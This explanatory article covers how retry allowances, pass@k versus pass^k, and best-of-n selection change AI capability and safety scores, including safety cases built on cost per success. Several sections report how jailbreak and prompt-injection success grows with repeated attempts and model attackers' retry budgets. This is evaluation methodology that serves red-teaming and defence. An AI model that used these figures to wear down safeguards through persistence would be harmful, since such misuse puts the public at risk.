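# How retry allowances and best-of-n selection distort AI capability and safety evaluations

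## What an attempt is and what a score claims

In an AI evaluation, someone gives a model a set of tasks and counts how many it completes. Developers publish the scores when they release a model, and buyers use them to compare products. Safety researchers and governments also use them to judge, for instance, whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or whether its safeguards withstand attempts to get around them.

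A model can give different outputs when it gets the same request twice, so a score depends on how many tries the evaluator allowed and which of them counted. A retry allowance lets the model try a task again after a failure. Best-of-n selection keeps the highest-scoring of several outputs. Both are ordinary engineering practice and often sensible, but either can move a score by tens of percentage points without any change to the model. A reader who sees only the final percentage can't tell whether this has happened.

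### Why identical requests give different results

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software samples one, meaning it draws a token at random according to those probabilities. Raising a setting called the temperature gives unlikely tokens a better chance of being drawn, and at temperature 0 the software always picks the most likely token.

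In practice, results vary even at temperature 0, which should make them repeatable. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) describes a test in which the company asked a large open-weight model about the physicist Richard Feynman a thousand times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All thousand matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The answers differed because computers round off when they add, so the order of the additions slightly changes the total. A busy server handles requests in larger batches and may add in a different order from an idle one, so a user's answer depends slightly on how many other people are using the service. When the company used routines that keep the order fixed, all thousand answers matched, but generation was slower. *M-GATE* (2026),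 a grammar and translation benchmark, points out that the rounding only matters where two candidate words are almost tied.

An agent's run offers many more chances for such a tie than a short answer does. An agent is a model that works through a task in steps, reading files and running commands, and each step depends on everything before it. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) traces two runs of the same model at temperature 0 on a task to add a feature to Django, a web framework. The outputs matched for 93 tokens. At the 94th, one continued with "search for" a piece of code and the other with "check" the source. In the first run, the model looked inside a single file, put its new code in the wrong place and broke the program. In the second, it looked through the whole directory and solved the task. Across 60,000 runs on a standard set of 500 software-repair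 tasks, the score from one pass through the set varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which of ten identical passes was used. Setting the temperature to 0 did not narrow the spread.

The overall score can also stay the same while individual results change, because new passes offset new failures. In *ComponentBench* (2026), a test of agents that operate web pages, GPT-5 mini passed 52.5% of tasks in each of two runs with the same setup, yet 17.3% of the tasks had a different outcome the second time. *WatchPoint* (2026), a web-development benchmark, reports that 113 of 980 coding tasks changed between pass and fail across two runs at temperature 0.

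Some evaluators set the temperature to 0 anyway to reduce noise, but this can change what they are measuring. One coding agent that Bjarnason and colleagues tested solved 31.4% of tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at temperature 0, so an evaluator who used temperature 0 would have measured a noticeably weaker system than the one people use. *GYROval* (2026) repeats a similar warning from Evan Miller, who has written on the statistics of evaluations. In one simple true-or-false example, moving to temperature 0 shifted the expected score from two thirds to three quarters and tripled its variance.

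A single result is one draw from the range of results the model could have produced. Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, ran five agents five times each on 108 professional tasks and found that between 18% and 46% of tasks, depending on the agent, changed band (pass, partial or fail) across runs. Any percentage computed from such results rests on an assumption about how many draws the model gets, even if the report doesn't state the number. When the number is unstated, it is often one.

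### Attempts, checkers and scores

An attempt is one complete try at a task, from a fresh start to a scored result. The fresh start matters because a model that can see its earlier failure is doing something different from one that can't. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, calls this a "trial".

The checker decides whether an attempt succeeded. It can be a suite of software tests, a classifier, another model or a person. The harness is the software that runs the model on the task, gives it tools and applies limits and retries. Anthropic's guide points out that an evaluation of "an agent" always evaluates the model and the harness together.

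The attempt budget, k, is the number of attempts the model, the user or the attacker is allowed under the claim. The number of recorded attempts, n, is how many the evaluator actually ran on each task. The two can differ. For example, an evaluator can run ten attempts per task and use them to estimate the result a user would get with three.

The common scores then follow:

- pass@1 is the average chance that a single attempt succeeds.
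- pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds.
- pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the chance that all k attempts succeed.

All three average over the tasks in the test, and they are equal at k = 1. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) introduced pass^k for customer-service agents in *τ-bench*. They reasoned that pass@k suits discovering a solution, where one good result is enough, while a shop needs its agent to handle the same return correctly every time. GPT-4o, then a leading model, completed about 61% of their retail tasks on a single attempt, but its pass^8 was about 25%.

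Best-of-n selection means producing n outputs, runs or model versions and keeping the one that scores highest. It can look like pass@k, but it adds a selection step, and the result depends on how good that selection is. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had coding agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, threw out the attempts that broke the data rules and kept the best of three. This reliably gave them a better program, but it did not show which agent was better, because identical runs of one agent and model differed more than the average results of the different agent-model pairings did.

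Security tests usually report an attack success rate, or ASR. The attack may be a jailbreak, which is a prompt designed to get past a model's refusals, or a prompt injection, which hides instructions in material that an agent reads. ASR can mean either the share of attempts that succeed or the share of harmful goals for which at least one attempt succeeds. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found that its meaning differs between studies and even within them. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives an indirect prompt injection rate of 3.77%, counted over attempts. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives 20.0% for the same model within 15 attempts. The two percentages shouldn't be compared directly, because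 they are counted differently and come from different tests.

### How a small chance grows

Suppose every attempt at a task has the same chance p of success, and the outcome of one attempt has no bearing on the next. An attempt fails with chance 1 − p, and all k attempts fail with chance (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is whatever remains:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt independently has a p = 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 40.1% in ten attempts and 99.4% in a hundred.

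In *Pass@k is Mostly Bunk*, Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, makes the same calculation with a twenty-sided die, which has a pass@100 of 99.4% despite having no ability. Brooker objects that people don't use software this way, because someone who gets one good result in ten tries concludes that the product is junk. But Brooker grants that paying for ten attempts to get one success can be worthwhile when the tasks are simple, the checker is reliable and no person has to sift through the failures.

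The chance that all k attempts succeed is p^k, which falls as k grows, while pass@k rises. In an example from Anthropic's guide, an agent that succeeds 75% of the time has about a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row, but its pass@3 is 98%.

### One set of results, three scores

An invented example shows the scores side by side. An evaluator gives a model ten tasks and runs ten attempts at each.

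| Tasks | Successes per task, out of 10 | Total successes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 10 | 40 |
| 5 and 6 | 5 | 10 |
| 7 and 8 | 1 | 2 |
| 9 and 10 | 0 | 0 |

The model succeeded on 52 of 100 attempts, so its pass@1 is 52%. It solved eight of the ten tasks at least once, a pass@10 of 80%. It solved four of them every time, a pass^10 of 40%. (Putting the 52% average into the formula above would predict a pass@10 of 99.9%, which is far too high because the tasks are not equally hard.)

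If the evaluator had run each task only once, the score could have been anywhere from 40% to 80%. If the success rates in the table are the model's true rates, the score would be 40% about one time in five, 50% a little under half the time, and 60% roughly three times in ten.

A user who brings the model a similar mix of work and tries each job once can expect a 52% success rate. That average doesn't describe any single task, since the model is dependable on four of them and close to useless on another four. For a company that wants to hand over a job and stop checking it, the 40% figure is a better guide.

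Suppose the ten tasks in the table are harmful requests and a success is a harmful answer. The attack success rate is then 52% counted by attempt and 80% counted by request. An attacker who can ask ten times and recognise a good answer cares about the 80%. The safeguards held through all ten attempts on only two requests, so the defence's pass^10 is 20%. The attacker's pass@k and the defence's pass^k always add up to 100%.

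A regulator could need any of these numbers. To judge whether the model can do something dangerous at all, the regulator needs the 80% figure, provided that the people it is worried about could make ten attempts. The 40% figure is the relevant one for a claim that the model is fit to run a public service. The regulator can't use a score of 80% if it is reported without the number of attempts allowed.

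Real results show the same pattern. *E-Bench* (Zheng, Zou and colleagues, 2026) gave eleven models three attempts at each of 323 tasks in simulated versions of a game platform, a music service and a meeting tool. Kimi-K3, the strongest model, succeeded on 73.8% of attempts, solved 87.6% of tasks at least once and solved 58.8% on all three attempts. The models' ranking also depended on the score used. Claude Opus 4.8 ranked above GPT-5.5 on tasks solved at least once (84.3% to 83.0%) but below it on tasks solved on all three attempts (50.8% to 57.6%).

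*Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls pass@3 a "capability ceiling" and pass^3 a "reliability floor". In its tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the same ceiling of 82.9%, but their floors were 67.8% and 57.8%, respectively. The labels are useful but a bit too strong, since a fourth attempt could raise the ceiling or lower the floor.

The gap between pass@1 and pass@5 is sometimes small. *cua-speedrun* (2026) reports five runs of GPT-6 Astra on each of 50 computer-use tasks. The model solved 42 tasks in all five runs, two in four runs and six in none, so its pass@1 was 87.2% and its pass@5 was 88.0%. *Fork-and-Flush* (2026), a study of AI research agents, offers a plausible explanation: an agent's results vary most on tasks at the edge of its ability, because it always solves the easy ones and always fails the ones far beyond it. If so, the attempt budget matters most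 on the tasks evaluators use to find a model's limits.

### Two opposite errors

Allowing many attempts can make a model look more capable than it is in use. In Bjarnason and colleagues' study, the agent DeepSWE-preview had a pass@1 of 34.4% and a pass@5 of 52.9%. Reporting only the pass@5 would suggest that the agent fixes most bugs. But a programmer who runs it once per bug would see it fail about two times in three, and it fixed only 15.5% of the bugs on all five attempts.

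Conversely, a single attempt can make a model look safer than it is under persistent misuse. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, an old open-weight model, with no jailbreak applied. None succeeded in the baseline test. When the researchers collected 100 responses to each identically worded request, a model acting as checker counted a success for half of the requests. Some responses were incoherent or off topic, and a cruder checker that only looked for refusal phrases put the figure at 100%, so the exact rate is somewhat uncertain. Even so, the baseline refusals were poor evidence of how the model would respond to repeated attempts.

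Newer models show the effect too, to very different degrees. In the results on Schneier on Security, prompt injection against GPT-5.6 Sol worked 3.1% of the time with a single attempt and 20.0% of the time within 15 attempts. Against Claude Opus 5, it worked only 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts. The setting can matter as much as the model. VentureBeat reports that one attack on the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 failed on all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, while in a graphical interface without safeguards it worked 17.8% of the time at the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th.

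No single convention for the number of attempts prevents both overstated capability and understated risk. If every evaluator reported one attempt, coding scores would be closer to what users see, but many safety results would be falsely reassuring. A standard of a hundred attempts would catch more safety failures but make mediocre agents look excellent.

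## Choosing how many attempts a claim needs

Before running an evaluation, an evaluator has to decide what claim the score should support. "The model can fix this bug" may be a claim about a programmer who accepts the first answer, or about a script that keeps trying until the tests pass, and those claims need different attempt budgets. The evaluator can usually set the budget by asking whether the user can try again, whether they can recognise a success, and how much a failure would harm them.

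| Person in the claim | Can they retry? | Can they recognise success? | What does a failure cost? | Fitting measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User who relies on one answer | Yes, but to no purpose | No, or too late | The harm a wrong answer does | pass@1, or pass^k for repeated use |
| User who checks and retries | Yes | Yes, cheaply | One more attempt and one more check | pass@k, up to the price they would pay |
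| Attacker who needs one success | Yes | Usually | The price of the attempt | pass@k at the attacker's budget, with the cost |
| Attacker whom a failure can expose | Only until detection | Usually | Possibly the whole operation | Chance of success before detection |

### Users

Suppose someone asks a model how much of a medicine to take and acts on the reply. They could ask again, but if the second answer differed, they wouldn't know which to trust. The attempt budget for this use is therefore 1, and the measure is pass@1.

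For someone who relies on the model repeatedly, the measure is pass^k, the probability that all k attempts succeed. Even a 99% success rate gives only a 37% chance of completing 100 independent jobs without a failure. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, notes in a review of capability metrics (2026) that going from 95% to 100% reliability can be worth far more than going from 40% to 45%. One remedy in the review is to count the nines in the success rate p with the formula −log10(1 − p), which scores 90% as 1, 99% as 2 and 99.9% as 3.

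Retries are more useful to a programmer with a good test suite, because the tests show when to stop. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the programmer needs 1/p attempts on average. If each attempt costs c and each check costs v, the average cost of one success is (c + v)/p. For example, suppose an attempt costs $0.50 and succeeds 20% of the time. A success then costs $2.50 on average if checking is automatic and free, but $102.50 if each check takes $20 of an engineer's time. With the same model, ten attempts would cost up to $5 in the first case and up to $205 in the second.

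In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic describe running the model several hundred times on FFmpeg, a widely used video library, for roughly $10,000. A tool that detects memory errors confirmed the flaws, and the team had not yet seen a false positive. A large k suits a search like this, where findings are easy to check. But people still had to judge how serious each flaw was, and Anthropic hired security contractors to validate reports by hand before passing them on.

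### Attackers

An attacker who breaks into a computer system usually knows it at once. *When Success Rates Mislead*, from Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities, describes conditions that also let such an attacker retry freely, including many possible targets, failures that leave the target unchanged, weak consequences for getting caught, and defenders who struggle to tell real threats from background noise. The attempt budget, k, is then the attacker's money divided by the price of an attempt. An attacker with $1,000 can make 250 attempts at $4 each. Even if a single attempt works only 1% of the time, pass@250 is 92%.

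Other attackers can't afford to fail. A state-backed group going after one well-guarded system may alert the defenders with its first mistake and lose the route for good. Suppose an attempt succeeds with chance p, and a failed attempt leads to detection with chance d. Each attempt then has one of three outcomes: success, with chance p; detection, with chance (1 − p)d; or nothing, after which the attacker tries again. Only success and detection end the series, so

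chance of success before detection = p / (p + (1 − p)d)

With p at 5%, an attacker who is always caught after a failure has a 5% chance of success, which is pass@1. The chance rises to 21% if one failure in five is detected, and to 84% if one in a hundred is. The formula assumes independent attempts and unlimited money, but it shows why pass@100 gives little information about a target that responds to failures.

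The same test can inform claims about attackers who can retry freely and attackers who get a single try, if the evaluator reports both how many scenarios the model solved at least once and its average success rate. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* states that the model solved 7 of 11 long attack scenarios at least once, which matters more for the first kind of attacker, and that its average success rate across attempts was 28%, which matters more for the second.

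### Expected cost per success

A success rate leaves out what the attempts cost. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) points out that the usual attack success rate counts an attack as a full success whether it took one query or the whole budget. Irregular proposes also reporting the expected cost per success, which is the total cost of all runs divided by the number of successful ones. If a model succeeds in 1% of runs and each run costs $1, a success costs $100 on average. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) defined the same ratio earlier for language models in general. The ratio follows from the 1/p rule above and also assumes that attempts are independent.

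Irregular gives two results for a leading model on its own hacking challenges:

| Challenge | Success rate | Average cost per run | Cost of a successful run | Expected cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a misused encryption scheme | 1.7% | $3.81 | $2.87 | $224 |
| Moving through a network and exploiting a known flaw | 4.16% | $40.18 | $7.15 | $965 |

The model solved the second challenge more than twice as often as the first, which makes the second look easier, but each success there costs over four times as much. Part of the difference comes from the test's limits, because Irregular stopped each run after 100 steps in the first challenge and 1,000 in the second.

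Successful runs are cheap because they stop at the goal, while failed ones often continue to the limit. Neither $2.87 nor $7.15 is the price of an attack, because nobody knows beforehand which run will work. Carlini and colleagues make the same point about a search for flaws in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The run that found the most serious flaw cost under $50, but that figure "only makes sense with full hindsight" because the team had paid nearly $20,000 for a thousand runs. Those runs also produced several dozen other findings, so $20,000 isn't the price of a single flaw either.

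The $224 is an average, so at a 1.7% success rate, an attacker who spends that much has about a 63% chance of at least one success. Reaching a 95% chance takes 175 runs, or roughly $670. Irregular doesn't state how many runs it made, so the averages may also be unreliable. A rate of 4.16% is about one success in 24 runs, and if there were only 24 runs, one more success would have halved the average cost.

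The result also depends on when the evaluator cuts a run off. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes tests run with Irregular in which the cost per success on hard challenges first fell and then rose as the limit on run length increased. Very short runs seldom succeed, and past a certain length the extra money mostly goes to runs that have already gone wrong. AISI suggests calculating the cost per success at several limits and finding the lowest. That figure is the more relevant estimate for an attacker who can choose the limit.

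Irregular lists further limitations of cost per success. Prices fall, so a task that costs $500 today might cost $50 in a year, and reports should give token counts as well as dollars. A skilled group may have better tools than the evaluator and pay less per success, while a novice who can't build the evaluator's harness pays more. Test environments often lack the monitoring of a live system, and where a failure exposes the attacker, the chance of success matters more than the price. Cost per success also has no finite value when every attempt fails. Irregular asks evaluators to report how much they spent before stopping in such cases, because spending $10,000 without a solution is very different from spending $2. How far a string of failures rules out a capability is a separate statistical question.

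Irregular has a commercial interest in its proposal, which favours longer and more expensive testing. It sells evaluations, says several leading AI companies use its testing platform, and tested GPT-5.6 Sol together with OpenAI. But anyone can check the arithmetic, and both an earlier academic paper and a government institute have used the same ratio. The company's conclusion is weaker. It would count a challenge with a low success rate and a manageable cost as "practically solved", which is true for an attacker with free retries and a comparable harness but for few others.

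The cost of breaking safeguards can also measure their strength. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, estimated the expected cost of finding one broadly effective jailbreak for each of several leading models and found that this cost varied more than a hundredfold.

### From attempts to yearly harm

A developer can't estimate expected harm from the resources needed for one success alone, because harm also depends on how many people try and how long they persist. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) combines these quantities in one calculation. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system's risk stays below a stated level. What the paper calls an "attempt" is much bigger than one run of a model and would be more clearly called a "campaign". In each one, a novice with less than $30,000 spends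 over two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm and may send the assistant many requests.

The calculation goes as follows:

1. Experts estimate the number of campaigns per year (a), the damage from a successful one (D) and how long people are willing to keep going.
2. They estimate p(t), the chance that a campaign of length t succeeds without the AI assistant. Averaging p(t) over the campaign lengths gives an overall success chance, and a × D × that chance is the expected yearly harm. In symbols, R = aD∫p(t)f(t)dt, where f(t) describes how common each length is.
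3. They repeat the calculation for an assistant without safeguards, using the results of dangerous-capability tests to raise p(t).
4. A red team, meaning people paid to get past the safeguards, measures how much extra time it takes to get the harmful requests answered. If one month of work now takes three, a three-month campaign has the success chance that a one-month campaign had before.
5. The developer calculates the yearly harm again with the slower progress and subtracts the harm expected without the assistant. The remainder is the harm that the assistant adds.

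As a hypothetical example, suppose there are 100 campaigns a year, half lasting two months and half lasting six, and each success does $10 million of damage. Suppose also that the safeguards triple the time any piece of work takes.

| Situation | Success chance, 2 months | Success chance, 6 months | Average | Expected yearly harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0.1% | 0.9% | 0.5% | $5 million |
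| Assistant without safeguards | 1% | 5% | 3% | $30 million |
| Assistant with safeguards | 0.2% | 1% | 0.6% | $6 million |

With safeguards, a six-month campaign has a 1% chance of success because it gets only as far as a two-month campaign did without them. The assistant adds $25 million a year without safeguards and $1 million with them. Both figures would double if twice as many people tried, even with the same test scores.

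The model represents the consequences of failure as added time. During the main test, the developer leaves red-team accounts active, tells testers when they would have been banned, and increases their recorded time by a separate estimate of how long it takes to get a new account. This works for bans, but added time poorly represents the consequences of a police visit, which matters because the safeguards in the example include reporting users to the authorities.

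The rules for submitting answers determine how well the simulated attacker can recognise success. Clymer and colleagues consider three versions. The most realistic penalises wrong submissions heavily, because a real novice who acted on bad information would lose time. A more cautious version lets testers resubmit without penalty, at most once every five minutes. The most cautious gives them the correct information in advance, so they can see where the model went wrong. The main example uses the second version, which lets testers check their answers in a way real novices couldn't. This is reasonable for a safety argument, where it is better to overestimate the attacker, but it would overstate what novices can achieve in practice.

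The researchers acknowledge that some of the model's assumptions are false. The model fixes the number of campaigns per year, although an easier route to harm could attract more people. It also treats campaigns as independent, although a jailbreak posted online would help all of them at once. To examine this second problem, the researchers simulated a sudden, complete failure of the safeguards. With their example values, risk took three months to cross the threshold, longer than the one month the safety case allows for the developer to respond. They describe the model as a toy with highly uncertain inputs, and AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents it as one of several possible approaches.

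The number of attempts may be the hardest input to estimate. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built similar models for hacking from the number of attackers, attempts per attacker per year, the chance of success and the damage, and let AI change all four. When nine security experts estimated AI's effect in one scenario, they disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attempts, than about probabilities. The researchers advise against using their exact figures for decisions.

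### One standard budget or several

If nobody knows how many attempts attackers will make, a standard attempt budget for all evaluations is appealing, mainly because it makes results comparable. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a published comparison in which a new jailbreak method had a success rate of 0.89 and an older one 0.31. The new method had 392 responses per harmful request to choose from, while the older one had a single response. Even with a 1% chance of success per response, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries is 98%, so the gap was poor evidence that the new method was better. They liken this to comparing two-year survival under one medical treatment with three-year survival under another. A fixed budget would prevent this mistake and stop evaluators from picking the number of attempts that makes their result look best.

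Reporting results for a single number of attempts can hide an important difference between models. For example, model A might always solve the same 30% of tasks and never solve the rest, while model B has a 10% chance of solving each task on each attempt. A leads 30% to 10% on one attempt, but B overtakes it at the fourth attempt and reaches 65% by the tenth. Both rankings are correct, and a standard of one attempt or ten would hide one of them.

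A standard can also go out of date. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 on five benchmarks, with token limits 10 to 1,000 times larger than usual. The newer models generally scored higher at large budgets, solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably. A low fixed limit therefore understates progress between generations, which is one of the comparisons it was meant to keep fair. According to METR's review, however, one reasonable budget is enough if scores barely rise with more spending.

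These experiments mostly lengthened runs rather than adding new attempts, and the two aren't interchangeable. McFadyen and colleagues found that splitting the same total budget across parallel runs helped most on question-and-answer tests and least on tasks where an agent works in a persistent environment.

Results from a very large budget reveal little about what a poorly funded attacker could do. Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) observe in *Beyond Success Rate* that tests of security agents commonly measure peak attacking ability under generous budgets. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting results across a range of budgets instead, because the high end shows what well-resourced groups could achieve and the low end shows how accessible the ability is to everyone else.

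An evaluator can report results for one attempt, for a larger number of attempts that other evaluators also use, and for the number that fits the specific threat. Readers can then compare models at the same k and see whether extra attempts still help. One set of recorded attempts can supply all three figures if it is large enough and the evaluator keeps every result. Chouldechova and colleagues found that, without such detailed records, a mismatched comparison often can't be corrected afterwards.

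Reporting results at several attempt budgets settles the dispute over comparability, but it does not show how many attempts a real attacker could make or whether a failed attempt would expose them. Those questions require evidence about attackers, such as their funds and how quickly defenders notice them. A developer who promises to withhold a model that scores above a threshold must also state, before seeing the results, the attempt budget at which the promise applies.

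## Deciding what counts as one attempt in an agent's run

An attempt budget means little until the evaluator has defined an attempt. This is easy for a question with a short answer, but an agent can fail and recover many times before it submits anything. In an example Anthropic published for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, the agent wrote a script to reproduce a bug, edited the source code, reran the script to check the fix and submitted its work after 12 steps. Other tasks took more than 100 turns, and sometimes the agent kept trying until it ran out of context, the amount of text a model can take in at once.

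Each of those runs still counts as one attempt. The agent could rerun its own script any number of times, but the tests that determined its score ran only after it submitted.

*VRL-Bench* (Bai, Miao and colleagues, 2026) defines an attempt the same way for agents that operate web pages. A trial begins when the environment resets and ends when the agent succeeds, fails or reaches the action limit. The paper reports model calls and tokens separately and doesn't count them as extra trials. It excludes LATS, an older method that can return to an earlier state and try a different action. On a shopping benchmark, LATS's published settings allow up to 30 × 15 × 5 = 2,250 candidate actions per task, but the original comparison gave it the same nominal budget of 30 as simpler methods.

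Whether an agent may undo its actions in a test should depend on what the test is meant to show. A coding agent should be able to undo an edit to a file, because a programmer can. But a test that lets an agent undo a payment will overstate how well it would do with real money, because real payments can't be unsent.

Many of these decisions are built into the harness without being stated. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) lists retrying and stopping among the harness decisions that contribute to every score. It cites outside measurements on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks, in which changing only the harness moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 percentage points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. Those gaps reflect every difference between the harnesses, so the share due to retries is unknown.

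### Kinds of retry

| Retry | May the evaluator leave it out of the count? | Does it change the ability measured? |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh restart, with no memory of the failure | No | No, but one good run is now enough |
| New try after seeing the earlier error | No, and it needs a separate label from a fresh restart | Yes, it adds the ability to use feedback |
| Change of course within a token or time budget, before submitting | Yes, if the report states the budget | Yes, it includes noticing one's own mistakes |
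| Another submission after the checker rejects an answer | No | Yes, it rewards guessing and using the rejection |
| Technical retry after a network fault or timeout | Yes, if the model neither caused the fault nor gained from it | No, unless handling faults is part of the task |
| Rerun ordered by the evaluator | Only under a rule fixed beforehand | No, if the choice of runs ignores success |

Limits on submissions matter most when answers are easy to guess. On a question with four options, a model that guesses at random succeeds 25% of the time with one submission, 50% with two different ones and 100% with four. If the answer is a long random password, extra guesses barely improve its chances. They can help more if rejection messages include a reason, so the report should state what each rejection reveals as well as how many submissions the agent gets.

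### Retries that see the error

Suppose an agent solves 30% of tasks on its first try. The harness then shows it the failed tests, and it solves 40% of the remaining tasks on its second try. In total it solves 30% + 0.4 × 70% = 58% of the tasks.

Now suppose the same agent makes two blind attempts at each task, meaning that it starts afresh the second time and learns nothing from the first failure. If it has a 30% chance on every attempt at every task, it solves 1 − 0.7² = 51% of the tasks at least once. It solves fewer if the average chance is still 30% but the tasks differ in difficulty. With a 50% chance on half the tasks and a 10% chance on the other half, it solves only 47%.

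Only the 51% is pass@2, though a careless report could give the 58% the same label because it also comes from two tries. The 58% applies to a user who has tests and passes the results back to the agent, and it partly measures how well the agent uses those results. The seven-point difference isn't a reliable estimate of how much the feedback helps, because the 51% assumes the tasks are equally difficult. To measure the effect of feedback, the evaluator has to run blind retries on the same failed tasks.

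*Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents* (Aphale and Singh, 2026) compared retries with feedback to blind retries, using a small open-weight model that writes programs for a simulated robot arm. The study allowed up to five retries on each of 252 failed first tries and reset the scene every time. The feedback was a short instruction matched to the type of failure, such as to grasp the object before lifting it. The model recovered 85.3% of the failures with feedback and 68.3% with blind retries. The advantage was similar when both methods could use the same number of tokens.

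The extra successes may have had little to do with learning from the failure. The recovery rate was 86.1% with instructions taken from other failures, chosen to have a different failure type where possible, and the same with a single fixed set of instructions for each task. When the researchers separately gave the model the fixed instructions from the start, along with a reworded request, its first-try success rate rose from 19.3% to 36.9%. General hints about the task probably explain most of the gain, although the results don't rule out a modest benefit from matching the instructions to the error. Bad hints also lowered the recovery rate. In one task, the robot had to hold a nut by its rim, but the feedback was to grasp the centre, and the recovery rate was 82.5% with feedback and 97.5% without it.

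Aphale and Singh define recovery@k as the share of tasks failed on the first try that the model solves within k retries. In the invented example, recovery@1 is 40% while overall success is 58%, so a report has to state which tasks are in the denominator.

Bai and colleagues found similarly mixed results when they tested newer models with Reflexion, a method in which the agent writes a note about its failure and reads it before the next try. Over six tries, Reflexion beat blind retries in four of six combinations of model and benchmark and did worse in two. On the shopping benchmark, GPT-5.4 nano scored 39% with blind retries and 55% with notes, while GLM-4.7-FlashX scored 50% with blind retries and 46% with notes. In one case the notes kept the agent on the wrong track through all six tries, while a blind retry picked a different product and succeeded on the second try. *Why Retrying Fails*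 (2026) points out that even without written notes, a retry within the same run differs from a clean restart because the failure stays in the agent's context.

Some standard coding scores already count attempts made after feedback. According to Epoch AI's *Aider Polyglot* page, a model that fails one of the benchmark's 225 programming exercises sees the test errors and tries again, and the main score is the pass rate after the second attempt. OpenAI reported 88% for GPT-5 on this benchmark in 2025. If that is the benchmark's main score, it shouldn't be treated as equivalent to another benchmark's pass@1 or pass@2.

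### How published scores count attempts

*CUA-SWE* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) separates fresh attempts from technical retries. In each of its 105 tasks, an agent repairs web, game, mobile or server software and can view the running program through screenshots. Each attempt starts with a fresh copy of the project and ends when the agent declares itself finished or reaches a limit. The evaluators then apply the agent's changes to a clean copy and run tests that the agent never saw. If the connection to the model fails and the software resends the request, the resent request counts as part of the same attempt.

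On the 29 game tasks, GPT-6 Astra solved 11 on the first attempt, 17 within two and 18 within three. It solved 10 on all three attempts. Wang and colleagues calculate pass@1 from the first attempt alone, which gives 37.9%, whereas the average over all three attempts is 50.6%. The first round looks unlucky, and anyone who saw only that round would have underestimated the model.

Other scores come from systems that run a model several times but submit one answer. In a 2024 test from the coding tool Aider, the harness alternated between GPT-4o and Claude Opus, starting with GPT-4o, until one produced a plausible solution. The first run alone solved 20.3% of 300 problems, and including the second raised this to 23.6%. Because a different model made the second try, and the harness stopped as soon as it had a plausible solution, the 23.6% is not a pass@2 score for either model.

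Anthropic gave two scores for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified in 2025. The first, 77.2%, is an average over ten trials, so it is a pass@1. For the second, 82.0%, the company generated several solutions in parallel, discarded those that broke tests visible in the repository and had a scoring model pick one of the rest. This is best-of-n selection rather than pass@k, so the 82.0% is better described as the pass@1 of a larger system made up of the model, the filter and the scoring model. The company explains each step in its methodology note and states that the hidden tests played no part in the choice, but it doesn't give the number of parallel solutions, so readers can't work out how much extra computation the 4.8-point gain required.

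The SWE-bench site says its Verified leaderboard ranks everything from simple agent loops to systems that run several times and review the results. A buyer comparing models should therefore look for entries with the same harness and the same number of internal runs. *When Agents Fail* (2026), a comparison of harnesses, reports both the best of four runs and the average of four, so readers can see how much a score depends on keeping the best run.

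### Test cases are not attempts

A coding task often comes with many tests, and a program has to pass all of them. *Beyond Pass@k* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an error in which the software that calculates pass@k counts each test as a separate attempt. The usual calculation takes n recorded attempts, c of them successful, and finds the chance that k of them, chosen at random, include at least one success. The faulty version sets n to the number of tests and c to the number passed.

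Suppose an agent makes one attempt at a task, and its program fails because it passes only four of ten tests. The faulty calculation counts each test as a separate attempt. There are 252 ways to choose five tests out of ten, and only six of them contain no passed test, so the calculation gives a "pass@5" of 1 − 6/252 = 0.976. Another agent also makes one attempt and fails, passing two of five tests. Its "pass@5" is 1.000, because choosing five tests from five always includes the two it passed.

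On simulated data, the error raised the average score from 0.042 to 0.966. The researchers found it in their own benchmark code. They write that current implementations make the same mistake but name no public benchmark that does, so their paper is better evidence that the error is easy to make than that it is common. They also rename the corrected score "reliability@k", which is unfortunate because it is still pass@k and readers could easily mistake it for pass^k.

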